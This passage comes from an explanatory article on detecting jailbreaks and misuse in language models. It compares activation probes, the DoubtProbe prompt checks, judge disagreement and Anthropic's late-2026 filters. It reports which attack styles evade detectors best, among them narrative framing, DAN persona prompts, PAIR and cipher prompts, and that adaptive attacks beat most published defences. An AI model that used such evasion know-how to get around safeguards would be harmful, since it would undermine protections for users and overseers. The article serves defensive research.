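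Narrative attacks were a harder problem than length. A language model had rewritten each harmful request as part of a story-like prompt, so these attacks are the closest in the study to fictional framing. The selected probe missed 42.5% of them, about five times its miss rate for plain short attacks. The highest moving average missed far fewer, but it also flagged 75% of harmless conversations about security. Even Gemini 2.5 Flash, which can recognize that the prompt is a story, missed a fifth of them.

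#### Asking for help in the doubtful cases

Kramár and colleagues also built a cascade, but its rule differs from Anthropic's. If the probe's score is very low or very high, the cascade uses that score to classify the input. Otherwise, it sends the input to a language model. One such cascade had a lower overall error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, though the error bars are wide enough that the ranking could change.

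Their overall error gives a percentage point of false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times the weight of a percentage point of missed attacks. If one prompt in 1,000 is an attack, then in a million prompts, a point of false alarms means 9,990 ordinary prompts are flagged, and a point of misses means 10 attacks get through. At that attack rate, the weighting still treats one missed attack as about as bad as 100 false alarms.

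The study informed the probes that Google now uses to detect cyber misuse in its public Gemini products. Those products can't rely on the probes alone because, as Kramár and colleagues acknowledge, their techniques don't much reduce the success of attackers who adapt to them.

### Checking a prompt without access to the model

A company that rents its model usually can't read the model's activations. DoubtProbe, which Yin and colleagues introduced in June 2026, needs only the prompt and a language model to examine it. The check runs while the protected model generates an answer, and the system holds the answer back until the check is complete. In a small timing test, this added about 5% to the waiting time.

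The structural check, which rebuilds a prompt from its parts and looks for losses, uses three separate calls to the language model. The call that rebuilds the request receives only an outline of the original. If two prompts produce the same outline but request different things, nothing written from the outline alone can match both requests. When a prompt hides its goal in a puzzle, the outline tends to omit that goal, and comparing the rebuilt request with the original shows the loss.

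A semantic check runs at the same time and tests directly whether the original prompt is harmful. DoubtProbe blocks the prompt if either check flags it. The table gives the percentage of saved attack prompts that succeeded on Qwen 2.5 72B. False alarms are averaged over two sets of harmless requests.

| Version | DAN prompts | PAIR prompts | Code and cipher prompts | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
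| No defence | 42.8 | 45.1 | 15.2 | 0.1 |
| Structural check only | 42.3 | 34.2 | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| Semantic check only | 32.6 | 4.9 | 8.7 | 1.3 |
| Both checks | 24.9 | 4.9 | 0.1 | 1.9 |

The structural check nearly eliminates attacks that use code and ciphers, but it does almost nothing against DAN prompts, which are fluent enough to survive the rebuilding. Persona prompts are the hardest group for the full system to stop, and a quarter of them still succeed.

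Even the 24.9% is hard to explain. Of the 390 DAN prompts, about 167 succeeded without a defence. The structural check alone stopped about two of these, and the semantic check alone stopped about 40. If the system blocks whatever either check blocks, together they should stop at most about 42, leaving a success rate of about 32%, not 24.9%. The checks or the model's answers must have varied between runs, so luck may explain some of the apparent benefit of combining the checks for DAN prompts. With Llama 3.1 70B in place of Qwen, the full system reduced the DAN success rate from 44.6% to 24.4%, so the combined result looks repeatable.

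Yin and colleagues don't give a separate figure for hypothetical prompts. The closest substitute is PAIR's prompts, which often use fictional settings, and for those all the detection comes from the semantic check. Protection against fluent attacks therefore comes mainly from asking a capable model whether the prompt is harmful, which is an older idea than the structural check.

DoubtProbe refused 2.2% of ordinary AlpacaEval requests and 1.6% of harmless OR-Bench requests that look suspicious. At the first rate, a service would refuse 22,000 of every million harmless prompts. That rate looks low next to the paper's AlpacaEval results for Llama Guard 3, which refused 83% of requests, and SmoothLLM, which refused 95%. But both would be useless at those rates, so the results seem more likely to reflect a problem with how the test ran the tools.

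### Attackers who adapt

Most of these figures come from fixed collections of prompts. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against attacks adapted to each one. The attacks got past most of the defences more than 90% of the time, although the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of them.

A low attack success rate on saved prompts is therefore weak evidence of how a detector will perform against a determined attacker. In Yin and colleagues' own adaptive tests, three automated attackers succeeded against DoubtProbe on 4%, 10% and 22% of 100 harmful goals. Those rates are much lower than 90%, but the researchers used existing attack programs rather than designing one around DoubtProbe's two checks.

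The evidence for Anthropic's classifiers is stronger because people attacked them for thousands of hours and could change their approach after each refusal. In the 2025 test, the organisers described the system's design to the participants and told them which answers had scored well enough. Payments of up to $15,000 encouraged them to persist, though someone who badly wanted the information might persist longer.

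### Judges that disagree about success

Mu's September 2026 comparison of six automated judges shows how much the choice of judge can change a measured success rate. In the smaller of its two datasets, which has 330 responses and no outright refusals, human annotators labeled 73 responses as successful jailbreaks. The published scores imply that the JailbreakBench judge counted about 85, including 30 false positives, and missed 18 real successes. JADES counted about 77, with 10 false positives and 6 misses.

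The totals look closer than the judgments behind them, because false positives and misses partly cancel out. They stop cancelling when real successes are rare. If *s* is the true success rate, *r* the share of successes that the judge recognises and *f* the share of failures that it wrongly counts, the measured rate is

$$s_{\text{measured}} = r\,s + f\,(1 - s)$$

If attacks on a defence truly succeeded 1% of the time, the JailbreakBench judge's error rates would produce a measured success rate of 12.3%, and those of JADES would produce 4.8%. This is the same false alarm problem, except that the judges are detecting successful jailbreaks rather than attacks. The inflation should be smaller for a defence that mostly produces plain refusals, which are easier to judge than the ambiguous answers in this dataset.

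Human labels aren't a perfect standard either. Three annotators labelled each response in Mu's other dataset, and their agreement was high, at 0.823 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Partial successes are especially hard to label. If the heroine's letter reveals that there was a funeral but not whose it was, one judge could reasonably call it a spoiler and another a failed attack. In Mu's comparison, partial successes count as jailbreaks, while in Anthropic's human tests an answer counted only if it had at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answer.

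Attackers can also exploit the way answers are graded. In the 2025 test of Anthropic's prototype, graders awarded points for each expected piece of information. Sharma and colleagues found that the best-scoring reports mostly relied on rewording a question until it was nearly harmless, or on very long answers that touched on many of the expected points. Many of those answers would have been less useful to a criminal than their scores suggest, so the grading probably made the defence look weaker than it was.

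### Misuse filters in late 2026

Anthropic now sells the same underlying model in two versions, Fable and Mythos, with different levels of protection. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, published on 9 November 2026, strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology allow the company to offer Fable to everyone. Organisations with a legitimate need can apply for Mythos.

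In its launch announcement of 9 June, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged that the models' filters would sometimes catch harmless requests. It put the share of affected sessions at less than 5%, which could still be tens of thousands in a million. But a user whose query set off the filter got an answer from Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, instead of a refusal. A false alarm then disrupts the user much less, so a company can set its filters to catch more.

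A wide margin did not stop every jailbreak. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that one jailbreak of Fable 5 led the US government to impose export controls, and that the model returned with a new classifier that blocks the technique "in over 99% of cases". The figure applies only to that known technique. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, so a service also has to notice repeated attempts.

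Anthropic had found no evidence of a "critical severity jailbreak" for Fable 5.1 by 1 September, according to its *System Card* (2026). The model's filters raised fewer false alarms than Fable 5's had at launch. But Anthropic kept a wider safety margin because the new model was better at hacking, and it expected to keep blocking some harmless uses. The finding is reassuring, but it covers only what testers had found by that date and does not rule out less severe jailbreaks.

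More capable models have since raised the standard the filters have to meet. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), an essay on slowing AI development. He wrote that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, which were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (quoted in CyberScoop, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, 2026).
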